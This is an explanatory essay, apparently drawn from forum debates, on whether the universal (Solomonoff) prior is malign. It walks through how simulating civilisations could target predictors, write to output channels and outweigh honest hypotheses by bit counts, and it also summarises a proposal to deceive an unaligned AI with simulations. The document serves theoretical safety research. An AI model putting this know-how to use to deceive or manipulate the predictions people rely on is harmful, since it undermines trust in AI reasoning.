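The log score of a distribution r on a string x is log2 r(x), so a distribution scores better when it gave a higher probability to the data that arrived. If the data really comes from q, the average advantage of q over r is

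Σ q(x) log2 q(x) − Σ q(x) log2 r(x) = Σ q(x) log2 [q(x)/r(x)].

The right-hand side is the relative entropy of q with respect to r. It can't be negative. The logarithm curves downward, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and therefore

Σ q(x) log2 [r(x)/q(x)] ≤ log2 Σ q(x) [r(x)/q(x)] = log2 Σ r(x) ≤ log2 1 = 0,

where the sums run over the strings to which q gives some probability. Reversing the sign gives the result. No distribution predicts the data behind important decisions better than q does, on average over those decisions. Christiano concludes that the logarithm of the attackers' weight can only increase, on average, as the data comes in.

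The average hides large differences between targets. Suppose q covers four targets, and a rival distribution r gives them equal probability.

| Target | q | r | Lead of q over r |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 25% | +1.49 bits |
| Second | 10% | 25% | −1.32 bits |
| Third | 10% | 25% | −1.32 bits |
| Fourth | 10% | 25% | −1.32 bits |

The average lead, weighted by q, is 0.64 bits, as the theorem requires, but q does worse than r on three of the four targets. A person who wonders whether to trust the universal prior is one particular target, and that person can't tell from the theorem which row applies.

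The honest hypothesis for the fourth target predicts that target's data far better than either distribution does. If it predicts the data with certainty, it leads q by log2(10), or 3.3 bits. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the same hypothesis gives almost no probability to the other three targets' data. It competes with the attackers only at the fourth target, where the result depends on how many bits each takes to specify.

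The argument also assumes that attackers can sample from q. In practice they would have only an estimate of it, and their average score would fall by the relative entropy of q with respect to the estimate. A rival closer to q would beat them. Cohen objects that the argument applies only to civilizations that have gained control of their program's whole output and deliberately made it resemble a sample from q, and he thinks such civilizations have very little weight to begin with.

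A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* predicts that the advantage of importance weighting shrinks to zero as the data gets longer, because the choice of reference machine would be correlated with the content of the data. New gains should be distinguished from those already made. Let E be the event that the data feeds an important decision made with a suitable machine. Compare a predictor that assumes E from the start with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. After the data x, the first predictor leads by log2 [P(E given x)/P(E)] bits.

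If P(E) is 2^−40, this lead develops as follows.

| Probability of E given the data so far | Lead |
|---|---|
| 2^−40 | 0 bits |
| 2^−20 | 20 bits |
| 1/2 | 39 bits |
| nearly 1 | nearly 40 bits |

The commenter is right that the gains stop once the data has made it obvious that an important decision is coming, because the assumption then predicts nothing further. But the attackers keep their lead unless they start to predict worse than their competitors.

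### Breadth against focus

Attackers lose log2(N) bits on each of N targets if they divide their weight equally. If they divide it unequally, they lose −log2(w) bits on a target that receives a share w. The next table assumes that attackers who concentrate on a single target would outweigh its honest hypothesis by a billion to one, or about 30 bits. The last column adds up the attackers' shares of belief over all the targets.

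| Number of targets | Loss on each | Odds, attackers to honest | Share of belief at each | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 billion to 1 | nearly 100% | 1 |
| 1 million | 20 bits | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 999,000 |
| 1 billion | 30 bits | 1 to 1 | 50% | 500 million |
| 1 trillion | 40 bits | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 million |

Attackers can add targets up to about a million while losing almost none of their share of each target's belief. Beyond a billion, more targets add very little to the sum of these shares, and going from a billion to a trillion only doubles it while requiring a thousand times as many simulations. If a target changes its decision only when the attackers hold at least half of its belief, going beyond a billion means they change no decisions, because their share falls below half at every target.

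Cohen points out that attackers who choose a single string to manipulate need far fewer bits, but will probably miss any given target. Suppose it takes 40 bits to pick out a particular important decision, and the attackers limit themselves to 2^33 decisions. They save 7 bits on each, but there is about a 99% chance that they leave out the target. Other civilizations would make different choices, so about 1% of them would still include it. Singling out those civilizations takes about 7 bits, which cancels the saving.

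Inhabitants of a universe like ours could use what they know about it to list our important decisions more accurately. But a program that contains a universe like ours takes more bits than one that contains just any inhabited universe, and Cohen argues that the extra length cancels the extra accuracy.

Christiano replied that attackers don't need to limit themselves to a few targets, since they can sample from all important predictions. The outcome then depends on which instruction has the higher probability, "read an output channel that a civilization controls" or "pick an important prediction". If it is the first, attackers control all the important predictions. If it is the second, they might control a few, but Christiano agreed that the fraction is too small to care about unless the two probabilities are very close. Cohen said this seemed about right, but they still disagreed about which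 instruction is shorter and so more probable.

### Telling a civilization from its near copies

To sample from important predictions, attackers must know which ones exist. They may know what young technological civilizations are generally like without knowing which of countless similar histories actually occur. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a version of this problem in a debate about a different use of simulations.

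*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity's descendants build AI that shares their goals, they should simulate many societies that fail to do so. They would watch the AI that takes over in each simulation and give it ten planets in the real universe if it left the humans on Earth alone. An AI that had taken over in reality would then have a reason to spare people, because it might be in one of the simulations. Some participants treated this as a trade between branches of the quantum wave function, which, on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, contains many histories, each with a weight.

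Soares asked how the distant traders could tell that our civilization had died, rather than some other plausible-looking human civilization with hardly any weight. He concluded that the amount they can offer for one particular civilization falls exponentially with the "leftover bits of entropy", meaning the uncertainty in their model beyond the uncertainty in the wave function. He compared the problem to a gas that was once compressed into a corner of a chamber and has long since spread out. Generating a plausible arrangement of the particles is much easier than concentrating probability on the arrangements that would return to the corner if physics ran backwards.

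For attackers on the universal prior, the leftover entropy corresponds to the relative entropy of q with respect to their estimate of it. Suppose they can narrow a target's history down to 1,024 equally plausible versions. If all of these occur in different branches, the honest hypothesis also needs 10 bits to specify the right branch, so the attackers are no worse off. If only one occurs, the honest hypothesis doesn't need those bits, and the attackers are at a 10-bit disadvantage. In that second case, 75 leftover bits would reduce their weight by a factor of about 4 × 10^22.

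Matolcsi answered that the simulators only need an AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation, not a copy of the real AI. The AI doesn't know which details are likely in reality either, so a surprising detail, such as its creator's name, is equally surprising whether or not it is simulated and shouldn't change its estimate. In his example, evolved life succeeds in half of all branches and runs two simulations of failed worlds in each of them. An AI that finds itself in a failed world should then put the chance that it is in a simulation at two thirds. Another commenter objected that this is wrong for an AI that reasons with the universal prior, because programs that locate a particular simulation inside a branch take more bits than programs that read the branch directly. Matolcsi thought the two kinds of program would be about equally long. The exchange ended with an offer to settle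 the disagreement with a $100 bet and a panel of judges.

For the strict universal prior, Soares's objection is stronger than Matolcsi's reply, because programs have to print the target's exact data, and attackers who spread their weight over histories that never happen lose most of it. Matolcsi's reply works better for a reasoner who thinks about simulators in general terms and can't calculate which histories are real. The simulations still have to match reality closely enough that this reasoner can't notice any difference.

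### Making the reference machine hard to predict

Xu's defence is to choose the reference machine using precise historical data, which would remove the part of importance weighting that depends on that machine. For example, a target might apply a fixed scrambling rule to every newspaper printed in a certain year and use the resulting number to select one machine from a long list.

Attackers who can't reproduce all of those newspapers exactly know only that the target is one of many reasoners whose machine might favour them. Xu guesses that the chance is between one in a million and one in a billion. The selection procedure then gives the target a correspondingly smaller value of m, a loss of 20 to 30 bits, but the 10 bits from the decision's importance remain. Xu hopes every civilization will decide that this particular decision is not worth its attention.

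The data has to be difficult to reproduce as well as unpredictable. Suppose the target tossed 20 coins to choose among about a million machines and the results appeared in its data. Attackers could write out the version of the data in which the coins favoured them. They would reach only about one in a million versions of the target, but there they would predict the tosses perfectly, while the honest hypothesis would lose 20 bits. If the target used the newspapers instead, attackers would have to work through about a million complete histories to find one that selected a suitable machine.

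The defence is also incomplete, whatever the choice of data. Whichever machine the target ends up with, some universes will have short descriptions on it, and their inhabitants may have attacked without knowing that they would be favoured. The target is safe only if potential attackers think that gamble is not worth taking.

Xu says the defence assumes that precise histories are hard to simulate and that attackers can't coordinate. Both assumptions could fail. Attackers with enormous computing power could reproduce the newspapers, learn which machine the target uses, and regain the whole advantage.

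Coordination could defeat the defence even if nobody can reproduce the newspapers. A civilization that expects to be favoured one time in a million has little reason to attack alone. But if a million civilizations, each favoured by a different machine, all attack for the same goal, one of them will be favoured whichever machine the target selects. They can't exchange messages, so each would have to work out what the others would agree to and trust them to reach the same conclusion.

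## Which output an attacker would write to

Attackers who have chosen a target must still put its data where a program will print it. Every program that computes their universe also contains an output channel, and many programs compute the same universe with different channels. For example, one program might print a 1 whenever a certain cell is on, while another might print nothing. The universe's history is the same in both, so its inhabitants could learn all of its laws and history without learning anything about these channels.

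Cohen shows why with a Turing machine that reads random bits from an input tape, computes on several work tapes, and prints on an output tape that it can never read. The inhabitants live on the work tapes, so nothing they observe depends on what the machine prints. Even if one work tape happened to hold a perfect copy of the output tape, they would have no way to tell.

The attackers therefore have to guess which events a program would read. Christiano suggests that they imagine someone who wants to extract bits from their universe, and work out which methods have the shortest descriptions. They can do this once they know their laws of physics and starting state. He thinks there is little use in a program marking the right place with a special signal, and that it is better to let the attackers guess.

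### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. He asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone who faced the same question, and a majority chose Grand Central Station. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that each person picks because it stands out and because the other person will probably see that it does.

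An output channel with a very short description partly resembles a focal point. The attackers and the target can't communicate, but both can rank channels by description length. Unlike in a coordination game, nobody on the target's side has to pick a channel. The universal prior includes every channel and weights each by its description length, so the attackers only need to estimate those weights, not predict anyone's choice. They can also write to several channels at once, whereas a traveller trying to meet someone without having arranged a place can wait at only one station.

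The ranking still depends on the reference machine, so attackers have to account for each target's machine when they choose targets. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes a passage from Christiano's 2016 post that weights each target by the share of its prior that goes to the attackers' universe and the particular channel they are using. A civilization that controls one conveniently placed cell would therefore favour targets whose machines describe that cell briefly.

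### Candidate channels

Cellular automata such as the Game of Life offer the clearest examples. Christiano considers an automaton that starts with a single non-zero cell. A program can refer to that cell without coordinates, so it is an obvious place to read. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu similarly argues that cells that start alive are easier to specify than others. He adds that a program needs fewer bits to report a cell's state than to report its opposite. His sampling rule reads one cell at long, regular intervals, and the program can set the interval to whichever large number of ticks is shortest to write.

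Xu also mentions rules that check whether a certain pattern is present in a region, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. The odd-or-even rule is short but would be very hard to control, since one stray change anywhere in the universe reverses the result. Attackers therefore need a channel that has a short description and that they can also control.

A universe more like ours may have no convenient starting cell. The table lists channels that Christiano proposes for such cases, with an obvious obstacle to each.

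| What the program reads | How attackers could write to it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-energy events | Run experiments more violent than anything in nature and vary one detail to encode each bit | No natural event may exceed them |
| The most frequent pattern | Make enormous numbers of copies, for instance with a quadrillion cameras | The copies must outnumber everything that occurs naturally |
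| Very large structures | Arrange matter in clumps the size of stars | The work is slow and uses a great deal of matter |
| Events at extremely late times | Arrange how matter is distributed when the universe comes apart | The civilization must last that long or leave machinery that does |
| Events that follow a trigger | Force some physical quantity through a sequence that would never arise by itself | Attackers must guess which trigger a short program would use |

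Several of these channels rely on superlatives, which can replace a long address. Suppose a universe contains 10^20 physics experiments. A program needs about 66 bits to pick out one of them by number, but "the most energetic" may take far fewer, and the attackers can make sure their experiment fits that description. They can't shorten the address of a machine this way if somebody has already built it for another purpose.

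Ordinary recording devices are awkward to read because they aren't part of the laws of physics. Christiano illustrates this with a hard drive in a universe that runs on the Game of Life. A program that reads the drive has to follow a moving object and recognize magnetized regions, which are patterns made of huge numbers of cells. Reading a fixed but scattered set of cells would be simpler. Reading one cell over consecutive ticks would be simpler still, and a civilization capable of extraordinary engineering could write the data there. Kosoy similarly assumes, in her story about the wizards, that the simulators use the simplest microscopic features of their universe that they can control.

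Christiano also argues that places near a distinctive starting point have an advantage over distant ones. Suppose the initial state fills a small region of an otherwise empty, unlimited grid. The weights of all output rules add up to at most 1, so a program can't give the same weight to infinitely many regions. Beyond some distance the weights must become very small, although a few distant places may remain easy to describe.

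### Channels that start too early

Many short rules start reading at the beginning of time. In the Game of Life, a rule that prints one cell's state at every tick will have printed an enormous number of bits before life appears. Those bits almost certainly won't match the target's data, so the program will lose its weight long before anyone inside it can use the channel. Distance can also make a channel unusable. Xu notes that most of our universe lies outside humanity's light cone, the region our actions can reach, so most of the simple places to read may be beyond our control.

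A commenter on Xu's post thought the argument failed because, by the time intelligent life evolved, its universe would have printed more bits than ours could ever read. The commenter couldn't see how a short program could print nothing until the inhabitants chose to write. Printing only the final state would not help either, because a settled Game of Life universe is almost all zeros or almost all ones. Xu replied that the universal prior pairs every computable universe with every computable channel, so suitable programs exist and only their length is in doubt.

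Xu gives an argument about program length that he attributes to Christiano. The honest hypothesis also has to specify the right starting point, since a program that predicts someone's typing must begin at one keyboard at one moment. The attackers' channel therefore only has to be simple compared with the other programs that predict the same data equally well, rather than with all other channels.

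Xu adds that a late start may take very few extra bits. Suppose a rule had to specify when a camera began recording, to the nearest second, counting from the beginning of our universe about 13.8 billion years ago. A number of that size takes about 59 bits. A much later but rounder time, such as 10^100 seconds, may take fewer, so attackers who are willing to wait can prepare for round starting times.

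Cohen objected that a rule that waits for intelligent life would need a cumbersome description of how to recognize it. Christiano's late channels avoid this because their rules don't mention life. Reading begins after a long delay, or after the inhabitants produce a pattern that has never occurred before. In reply to a question, Christiano accepted that the target's observations would eliminate the simplest programs, which start reading from a simple place immediately. He expects attackers to use similar programs that include a delay or a trigger.

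Cohen also considered inhabitants who believe that their program has been printing for a long time. If people are running the program to make predictions, its continued operation suggests that its output has matched their data so far. The inhabitants then have no reason to rearrange anything, because the ordinary course of events in their universe already produces a match. Christiano replied that a universe whose natural output happened to match somebody's data would be much rarer than one whose channel had not yet begun to print. His reply is convincing for data as long and irregular as a camera feed, because a universe whose output nobody had designed would have to match every bit by chance.

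### Channels that run too fast

A program can read a cell at every tick, but a civilization built from many cells may need trillions of ticks to work out one bit of the target's data. If the civilization tried to simulate the target while the program was reading, it would fall behind at once.

Xu answers that attackers can finish the simulation, store the results, and then send them through the fast channel. This removes the need to compute quickly, but the attackers still need a device that can set the cell to any value at every tick. He allows that the laws of some universes may rule out such a device. The limit on signal speed might do so in ours.

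Attackers would then look for the simplest channel they can control, such as a rule that reads the same cell less often. At one reading every million ticks, they could take 8 trillion ticks to write the megabyte of data that Xu associates with an important decision. If the slower rule is 5 bits longer than the fast one, its weight is 32 times smaller. That loss may matter when the attackers' hypothesis and the honest one have nearly equal weight, but it is far smaller than the loss from writing to a channel they can't control properly.

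### How many channels attackers need

A channel's weight falls so quickly with its description length that one or two channels can hold most of the total. For example, if the only channels that attackers can control have weights of 2^−20, 2^−22 and 2^−25, the first holds about 78% of the total weight and the first two together hold about 98%.

| Weight of the channel | Relative weight | Share of the total |
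|---|---|---|
| 2^−20 | 32 | 78% |
| 2^−22 | 8 | 20% |
| 2^−25 | 1 | 2% |

Attackers who write only to the channel with weight 2^−20 give up 22% of the total, a loss of about 0.36 bits. If they also write to the channel with weight 2^−22, they get almost all of the total. Xu concludes that a civilization might achieve a large fraction of its possible influence while using only very small regions of space.

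The example assumes that there are few long rules, but many more rules are possible at 25 bits than at 20. A thousand controllable channels of 25 bits each would outweigh a single 20-bit channel by about 31 to 1. Even in this unfavourable case, attackers who used only the 20-bit channel would hold about 3% of the total weight, a loss of only 5 bits, and they could recover part of that by writing to some of the other channels. Nobody has counted the controllable channels in any universe, so the true concentration is unknown.

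Attackers can raise their weight by writing the same data to several channels, as long as the channels don't conflict. For example, a cell near the starting point and a stream of high-energy particles can both carry the data. But a rule that reads a cell directly conflicts with a rule that reverses its value, because no setting of the cell gives the right data under both.

### Cohen's objection that nobody can guess the output

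Cohen accepts that some programs contain intelligent life but doubts that the inhabitants could choose a channel on any rational basis. He imagines a machine with two work tapes, an input tape, an alphabet of 0 and 1, and ten internal states. At each step the machine reads one symbol from each tape and is in one of the ten states, so it can face 2 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 80 situations. Its output rule determines whether it prints a 0, a 1, or nothing in each situation. There are therefore 3^80 possible rules, and specifying one takes about 127 bits.

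Cohen assumes the inhabitants know everything about how the machine computes their universe. They may discover, for example, that state 7 organizes most of what happens on the work tapes. They could not infer from this whether the machine prints anything in state 7, because the prior draws the output instructions independently of the others. He thinks a civilization that builds a huge beacon assumes without evidence that whatever matters most inside its universe also matters to the output.

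The inhabitants can't learn from experience either, since they never find out what the machine has printed. Cohen argues that intelligence and effort therefore give them no advantage. If a quantity can take any of 3^80 equally likely values and nothing reveals which is correct, a brilliant guesser does no better than someone choosing at random. He cites a general limit from information theory that the average logarithm of the probability a guesser assigns to the right answer can't exceed minus the entropy of the distribution. Here, that average is at best −127 bits.

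His objection about direction applies even if the inhabitants find the right place. For every rule that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally likely rule prints a 0 there. Whatever the inhabitants do is therefore as likely to make the next bit a 0 as a 1, so if they want a 1, they have no reason to prefer one action to another.

Cohen thinks the only reliable way to get inhabitants to guess correctly would be to build the right beliefs into them. A program could single out one location in its universe and make the output depend on it, and the inhabitants might come to regard the place as sacred. But sophisticated inhabitants would know that a strange-looking place is no more likely than any other to control the output, and they might want to use it for other purposes. The program would also need extra bits to create the place and to make the output depend on it in the way their superstition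 suggested, so intelligent life would no longer be producing the correct guess unaided.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano answered that the honest hypothesis faces the same difficulty. None of the 3^80 rules in Cohen's example would read the data from a particular camera. A rule that does so has to track the camera's position and interpret its circuits, which takes many more machine states. The relevant set is therefore all the ways to add an output mechanism to a given physics, most of which print garbage.

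He supposed that a fraction 2^−1000 of these mechanisms read one particular camera on Earth, and that a fraction 2^−600 read the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilization that controlled those events would start with a 400-bit advantage over the camera, even though any given program would almost certainly read a different channel. Both figures are invented, but they show how the attack could work despite a tiny chance of guessing correctly, since the camera's chance may be even smaller.

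Christiano challenged Cohen to propose a plausible rule for outputting a camera's bits such that Christiano couldn't describe a simpler rule for outputting bits a civilization controls. Even if a program searched through possible extraction methods until it found one with some special property, attackers could in principle give it a simpler target. The challenge doesn't prove that a simpler rule always exists, because nobody has compared the lengths of the two kinds of rule in a specified universe.

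In Christiano's view, Cohen's limit on guessing doesn't rule out the attack, because the attackers don't need to match the whole distribution of possible rules. They can ignore the overwhelming majority, which they could never control, and write to the most probable channels among the rest. If they can control the rules that read a camera, their best controllable channel must be at least as probable as any of those rules. The argument fails only when the camera's channel is more probable than every channel the attackers can control. It compares channels within a single universe, so it doesn't account for any difference in description length between the attackers' universe and the target's.

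Cohen and Christiano also disagreed partly because they described the inhabitants' position differently. Cohen imagined the inhabitants asking which program they are in and what it will print. Christiano pointed out that infinitely many programs contain them, all with the same events inside but different output rules. The attackers want to increase the combined weight of the programs that print a certain string, and they can succeed even if the program they consider most likely prints something else. Cohen thought the two descriptions were equivalent if the inhabitants reasoned correctly, though he found his own easier to use.

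Christiano addressed the direction of the output with an example in which the attackers know the target's data so far and want the next prediction to be a 1. Suppose the data is 0110. The attackers write 01101, using photons of one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that decodes the frequencies as they intended prints 01101, which matches the data and then predicts a 1. A program that decodes them the other way round prints 10010. Its first bit is wrong, so it is ruled out before it can predict a 0.

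Uncertainty about the code therefore halves the attackers' weight, a loss of one bit, without pushing the target's belief in the wrong direction. The honest hypothesis loses the same bit because a program could also read a camera's signals in reverse. Christiano accepted Cohen's symmetry argument for cases where the inhabitants have no data to match. For example, they can't change the fraction of strings in the whole prior that begin with a 1. Christiano's example works only because the attackers reproduce an existing record.

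Christiano saw two considerations in the camera's favour. A camera on Earth comes earlier in history than anything an advanced civilization builds. It also exists in a world with fewer remarkable things for a program to find, so a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read from it" would reach it more easily. He thought both effects were small. He tentatively concluded that attackers would have an overwhelming advantage if they devoted a larger share of their universe's space and history to controlling outputs than the target's universe devoted to cameras. This seems reasonable for rules that pick a place or moment nearly at random, but we can infer little from it about rules that pick something out by a special feature.

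Another critic asked Christiano why an awkward channel should hurt the attackers less than it hurts the honest hypothesis. He answered that a civilization can look for the least awkward channel available, whereas the person who built the camera never considered how a short program might find it. The critic eventually agreed. They also discussed predictors that accept questions or actions as input, where a program must specify how information enters its universe as well as how it leaves. Christiano had thought less about this case but expected the same reasoning to apply.

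### Points of agreement and what remained in dispute

Cohen conceded that some output rules need fewer additional machine states than others. This gives inhabitants who know their physics a reason to favour some channels over others, even though they can't check whether they are right. They had no such reason under the earlier figure of 3^80 equally likely rules.

Cohen also withdrew the claim that the attackers know nothing about the output. If their program has a large weight, its output must be fairly simple to describe for someone who already knows their universe. Writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in that universe makes the string simpler to describe, and therefore more likely to appear in the output. Simple variations on the string, such as its reverse, would become more likely by nearly as much. Cohen concluded that the restrictions on the attackers' control were severe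 but not total.

Cohen gave an everyday example of what such weak control might achieve. Inhabitants who wanted distant observers to believe that virtue pays could reward the virtuous people around them, which would very slightly raise the probability that the output conveyed that message. An attack on the universal prior needs more than this, because the program must print the target's data from the first bit onward. A string that appears in the middle of a long output is useless. Cohen's concession therefore helps the attackers only if they can also find a channel that starts in the right place.

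Christiano conceded in turn that the attackers can't know exactly how the output works. In 2016 he had suggested that attackers choose among conflicting channels at random, in proportion to their weights. Cohen objected that this was like a gambler who is offered either a certain prize of 0.9 or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 1, and who tosses a coin and then acts as if it had revealed the result of the gamble. Christiano agreed that a civilization with a good grasp of the possibilities would do better to concentrate on the single best set of channels.

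If two conflicting channels have weights of 2^−20 and 2^−22, attackers who choose in proportion to weight use the heavier channel 80% of the time and the lighter one 20% of the time. Their expected weight is 0.8 × 2^−20 + 0.2 × 2^−22, or 85% of what they would get by always using the heavier channel. Random choice isn't a good way to deal with uncertainty about the channel, though it can still save resources, as when a civilization attacks with a probability of 1%.

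They continued to disagree about how difficult the guess is. Cohen later estimated the difficulty in bits, then lowered his estimate after further discussion. He also argued that the attackers' channel should be compared with a direct program rather than a camera. A direct program has no inhabitants and picks out important data by explicit instruction. It would have to divide its weight among many targets just as the attackers do, so this division gives neither side an advantage.

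## How many bits the simulators cost compared with honest hypotheses

Attackers who have found a good channel still compete with every other program that prints the target's data. Only the differences in length between these programs matter. If all of them became 500 bits longer, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the posterior shares would stay the same. For this reason, Cohen warned against treating 10 bits as negligible. Although 10 bits is tiny compared with the full description of a world like ours, it may be large compared with the difference in length between two competing descriptions.

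A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* defines a civilization as malign with respect to a reasoner if, given the reasoner's observations, a world in which the civilization simulates the reasoner is more probable than the real world. Attackers can do harm without meeting this standard, since a target that assigns even 10% probability to their simulation might change its decision.

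### What each competitor has to specify

The attackers have two main competitors, the honest hypothesis and the direct program.

| Competitor | What its program must specify |
|---|---|
| Honest hypothesis | The target's universe, and a rule for reading the target's sensor |
| Attackers' program | A universe where life arises, a channel that a civilization controls, a decision to attack, and the choice of this target |
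| Direct program | An instruction to search possible universes for important data, and the choice of this target |

Any item that two competitors share cancels when we compare them. In a thread under Vlad Mikulik's 2018 clarification, Christiano points out that the honest hypothesis also has to specify a universe that can support life. The attackers therefore lose no bits to the honest hypothesis on that item. They do lose bits to the direct program, which searches through universes and doesn't have to start with an inhabited one. The choice of target cancels between the attackers and the direct program, but not between the attackers and the honest hypothesis, which reads the target's own sensor.

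The attackers have to beat both the honest hypothesis and the direct program. Suppose the attackers and the direct program each need 40 bits to choose the target, everything else takes 80 bits for the attackers and 30 for the direct program, and the honest hypothesis needs 200 bits in total. The attackers then need 120 bits, so they outweigh the honest hypothesis by 80 bits. But the direct program needs only 70 bits and outweighs the attackers by 50, which leaves them about one part in 10^15 of the target's belief. The target's predictions would be safe, because the direct program contains nobody with a motive to lie.

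Cohen concludes from this kind of comparison that the number of bits needed to find a camera on Earth never matters. He is right if the direct program is shorter than the attackers' program. If the direct program is longer, the attackers still have to beat the honest hypothesis, so the number of bits needed to find the camera does matter.

### Xu's estimate in bytes

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu estimates the length of a program that produces a civilization and reads data from it. He uses the Game of Life as an example and takes figures from code golf, in which programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task.

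| Item | Xu's guess | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 bytes | 32 |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes | 64 |
| Sampling rule | 2 bytes | 16 |
| Total | 14 bytes, rounded up to 16 | 112, rounded up to 128 |
| Reasonable range | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 |

The number of bytes needed to describe the rules depends heavily on the programming language. Xu lists answers of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, and uses the lowest because attackers can concentrate on targets whose machines describe their universe briefly. He then lowers it to 4 because a friend, who wrote the 96-byte version, thinks the 6-byte version contains about 4 bytes of information. The longest and shortest answers describe the same rules but differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits. Neth describes this dependence on the reference machine. Here it is many times larger than most of the differences that Cohen and Christiano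 discuss, so an estimate in tens of bits means little unless the machine is specified.

Xu estimates that the starting pattern takes 64 bits to specify, one for each cell in an 8-by-8 square. He guesses that a pattern of that size could give rise to intelligent life, because even smaller patterns do interesting things. The smallest pattern that grows forever has 10 cells, and a variant called HighLife has a 12-cell pattern that copies itself. The estimate is too high if many 8-by-8 patterns work, because the prior adds up their weights. For example, if one pattern in a thousand led to intelligent life, the figure would be only about 10 bits. If no pattern that small does, the figure would exceed 64 bits.

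Xu compares this total with the megabyte or more of data that he associates with an important decision, though he acknowledges "cart-horse issues" with that figure. The data must show that the target uses the universal prior, that the decision is important, and which reference machine applies. He infers that any program consistent with the data must be at least a million bytes long. A civilization takes up only 10 to 1,000 of those bytes, which would leave nearly a million for details that make an attack on this particular decision more likely.

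The inference confuses the size of the data with the length of its shortest description. The first 8 million binary digits of pi fill a megabyte, but a program of a few hundred bytes can print them. Similarly, the honest hypothesis computes much of the target's data from short physical laws instead of storing it. Only the part that no short program can predict, such as the results of random physical events, adds bits to the description. The size of the data limits how much evidence it can provide about which hypothesis is right. A megabyte can eliminate a false hypothesis that starts with a lead of up to about 8 million bits, but the surviving hypotheses may still be short.

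Xu gives no corresponding estimate for the honest hypothesis, so his 128-bit figure can't be used to determine which hypothesis needs fewer bits. The figure also excludes the bits needed to specify the civilization's decision to attack and its choice of target.

### Cohen's estimates

In 2021 Cohen estimated, in bits, most of the attackers' items and the direct program. Each figure measures a share of the prior's weight. For example, 18 bits for the emergence of life means that about one part in 262,000 of the weight is on programs in which goal-directed inhabitants appear. He didn't know how many bits it takes to get past trivial outputs such as an endless row of zeros, so he left that number out of the first and last rows.

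| Item | Point estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Life emerges | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The program's output has not yet begun | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| The inhabitants guess a channel they can control | 40, later 25 | 18 to 150, later 15 to 60 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Direct program | 30 | 18 to 100 |

Each range is Cohen's 50% interval for the point estimate he would reach after an hour of thinking alone and writing up his reasons. The ranges reflect how much he expected his opinion to change, and the true values could lie far outside them.

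Cohen lowered the channel figure after Christiano asked whether it meant the simplest channel an advanced civilization could control with modest resources. He said that controllability alone might take only 1 to 5 bits on some definitions, but that the channel also has to decode the data the way the inhabitants expect. Xu's sampling rule takes 2 bytes (16 bits), which is close to the low end of Cohen's revised range.

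The first five rows add up to 96 bits for the attackers, or 81 with the revised channel figure. The next table compares several totals with the direct program's. Totals based on the ends of the ranges use the original channel range.

| Case | Attackers | Direct program | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point estimates | 96 | 30 | 7 × 10^19 to 1 for the direct program |
| Revised point estimates | 81 | 30 | 2 × 10^15 to 1 for the direct program |
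| Low end for attackers, high end for direct program | 47 | 100 | 9 × 10^15 to 1 for the attackers |
| Low end for both | 47 | 18 | 500 million to 1 for the direct program |
| High end for both | 277 | 100 | 2 × 10^53 to 1 for the direct program |

The winner can therefore change even if every figure stays within Cohen's ranges. But he also says that the ranges are fairly correlated, so if one item takes fewer bits than he thought, the others probably will too. This makes the last two rows, where the direct program wins, more likely than the third. On Cohen's figures, the attackers would win only if several items independently turned out in their favor.

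The 30 bits for the direct program is the least certain figure, because nobody has written such a program. Cohen didn't know how to encode it and inferred that it must be fairly short because the concept is fairly simple. The English phrase "data that matters to important decisions" can be short because listeners already know what decisions are, whereas a program that starts from cells or particles has to define them.

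### Searching for patterns made on purpose

Christiano thought Cohen had compared the least efficient version of the attackers' program with the most efficient version of the direct program. The direct program may search across universes, while the attackers' program has to arrive at one suitable universe and one suitable channel by chance. A fairer comparison would use the shortest program that searches many universes for some pattern that civilizations make to influence the prior. This program would replace the first three rows of Cohen's table. Christiano found it hard to imagine a direct program without an obviously simpler counterpart of this kind.

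Christiano also questioned the two rows for the inhabitants' decisions. Together they come to 20 bits, which means only about one civilization in a million would try to influence the universal prior and intend to deceive. He called this fraction surprisingly low but not totally indefensible, since it depends on how many resources the attempt takes. He saw no reason to separate the two decisions, because a civilization that wants to influence predictors would plan from the start to imitate important data and then make a false prediction. Cohen had separated them because he thought 31 in 32 civilizations that tried to control their output would do so to avoid being shut down.

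A search can also remove most of the penalty for attackers being rare. If only one civilization in a million attacks, a program that picks one at random needs about 20 bits to hit an attacker. A program that searches for a beacon, a signal built to be found by such a search, skips every civilization that never built one. Christiano noted that such a program could avoid most of the 15 bits for deciding to imitate important data. It would still need some bits to single out an attacker if most beacon builders were honest.

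Cohen agreed that a search would save a significant number of bits. He thought this was usually true when a program picks something out on purpose instead of requiring it to happen naturally. But he insisted that the program look for patterns civilizations seem to have made, because patterns they merely could make might also occur without them. The program would also have to choose or combine beacons if it found several, and then convert their physical form into bits.

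Cohen thought a search for beacons closely resembles a search for important data, especially if the important worlds are the ones with civilizations. He also warned against assuming that a narrower category takes more bits to specify. For example, every prime has fewer than six factors, but a search for primes is probably simpler than a search for numbers with fewer than six factors. His very preliminary estimate was that the searches for beacons and for important data are within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

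This narrows the disagreement considerably. The next table keeps Cohen's 30 bits for the direct program and varies the other figures.

| Length of beacon search | Bits for decisions | Attackers' total | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (15 shorter than the direct program) | 5 | 20 | 1,024 to 1 for the attackers |
| 22 (8 shorter) | 5 | 27 | 8 to 1 for the attackers |
| 30 (equal) | 5 | 35 | 32 to 1 for the direct program |
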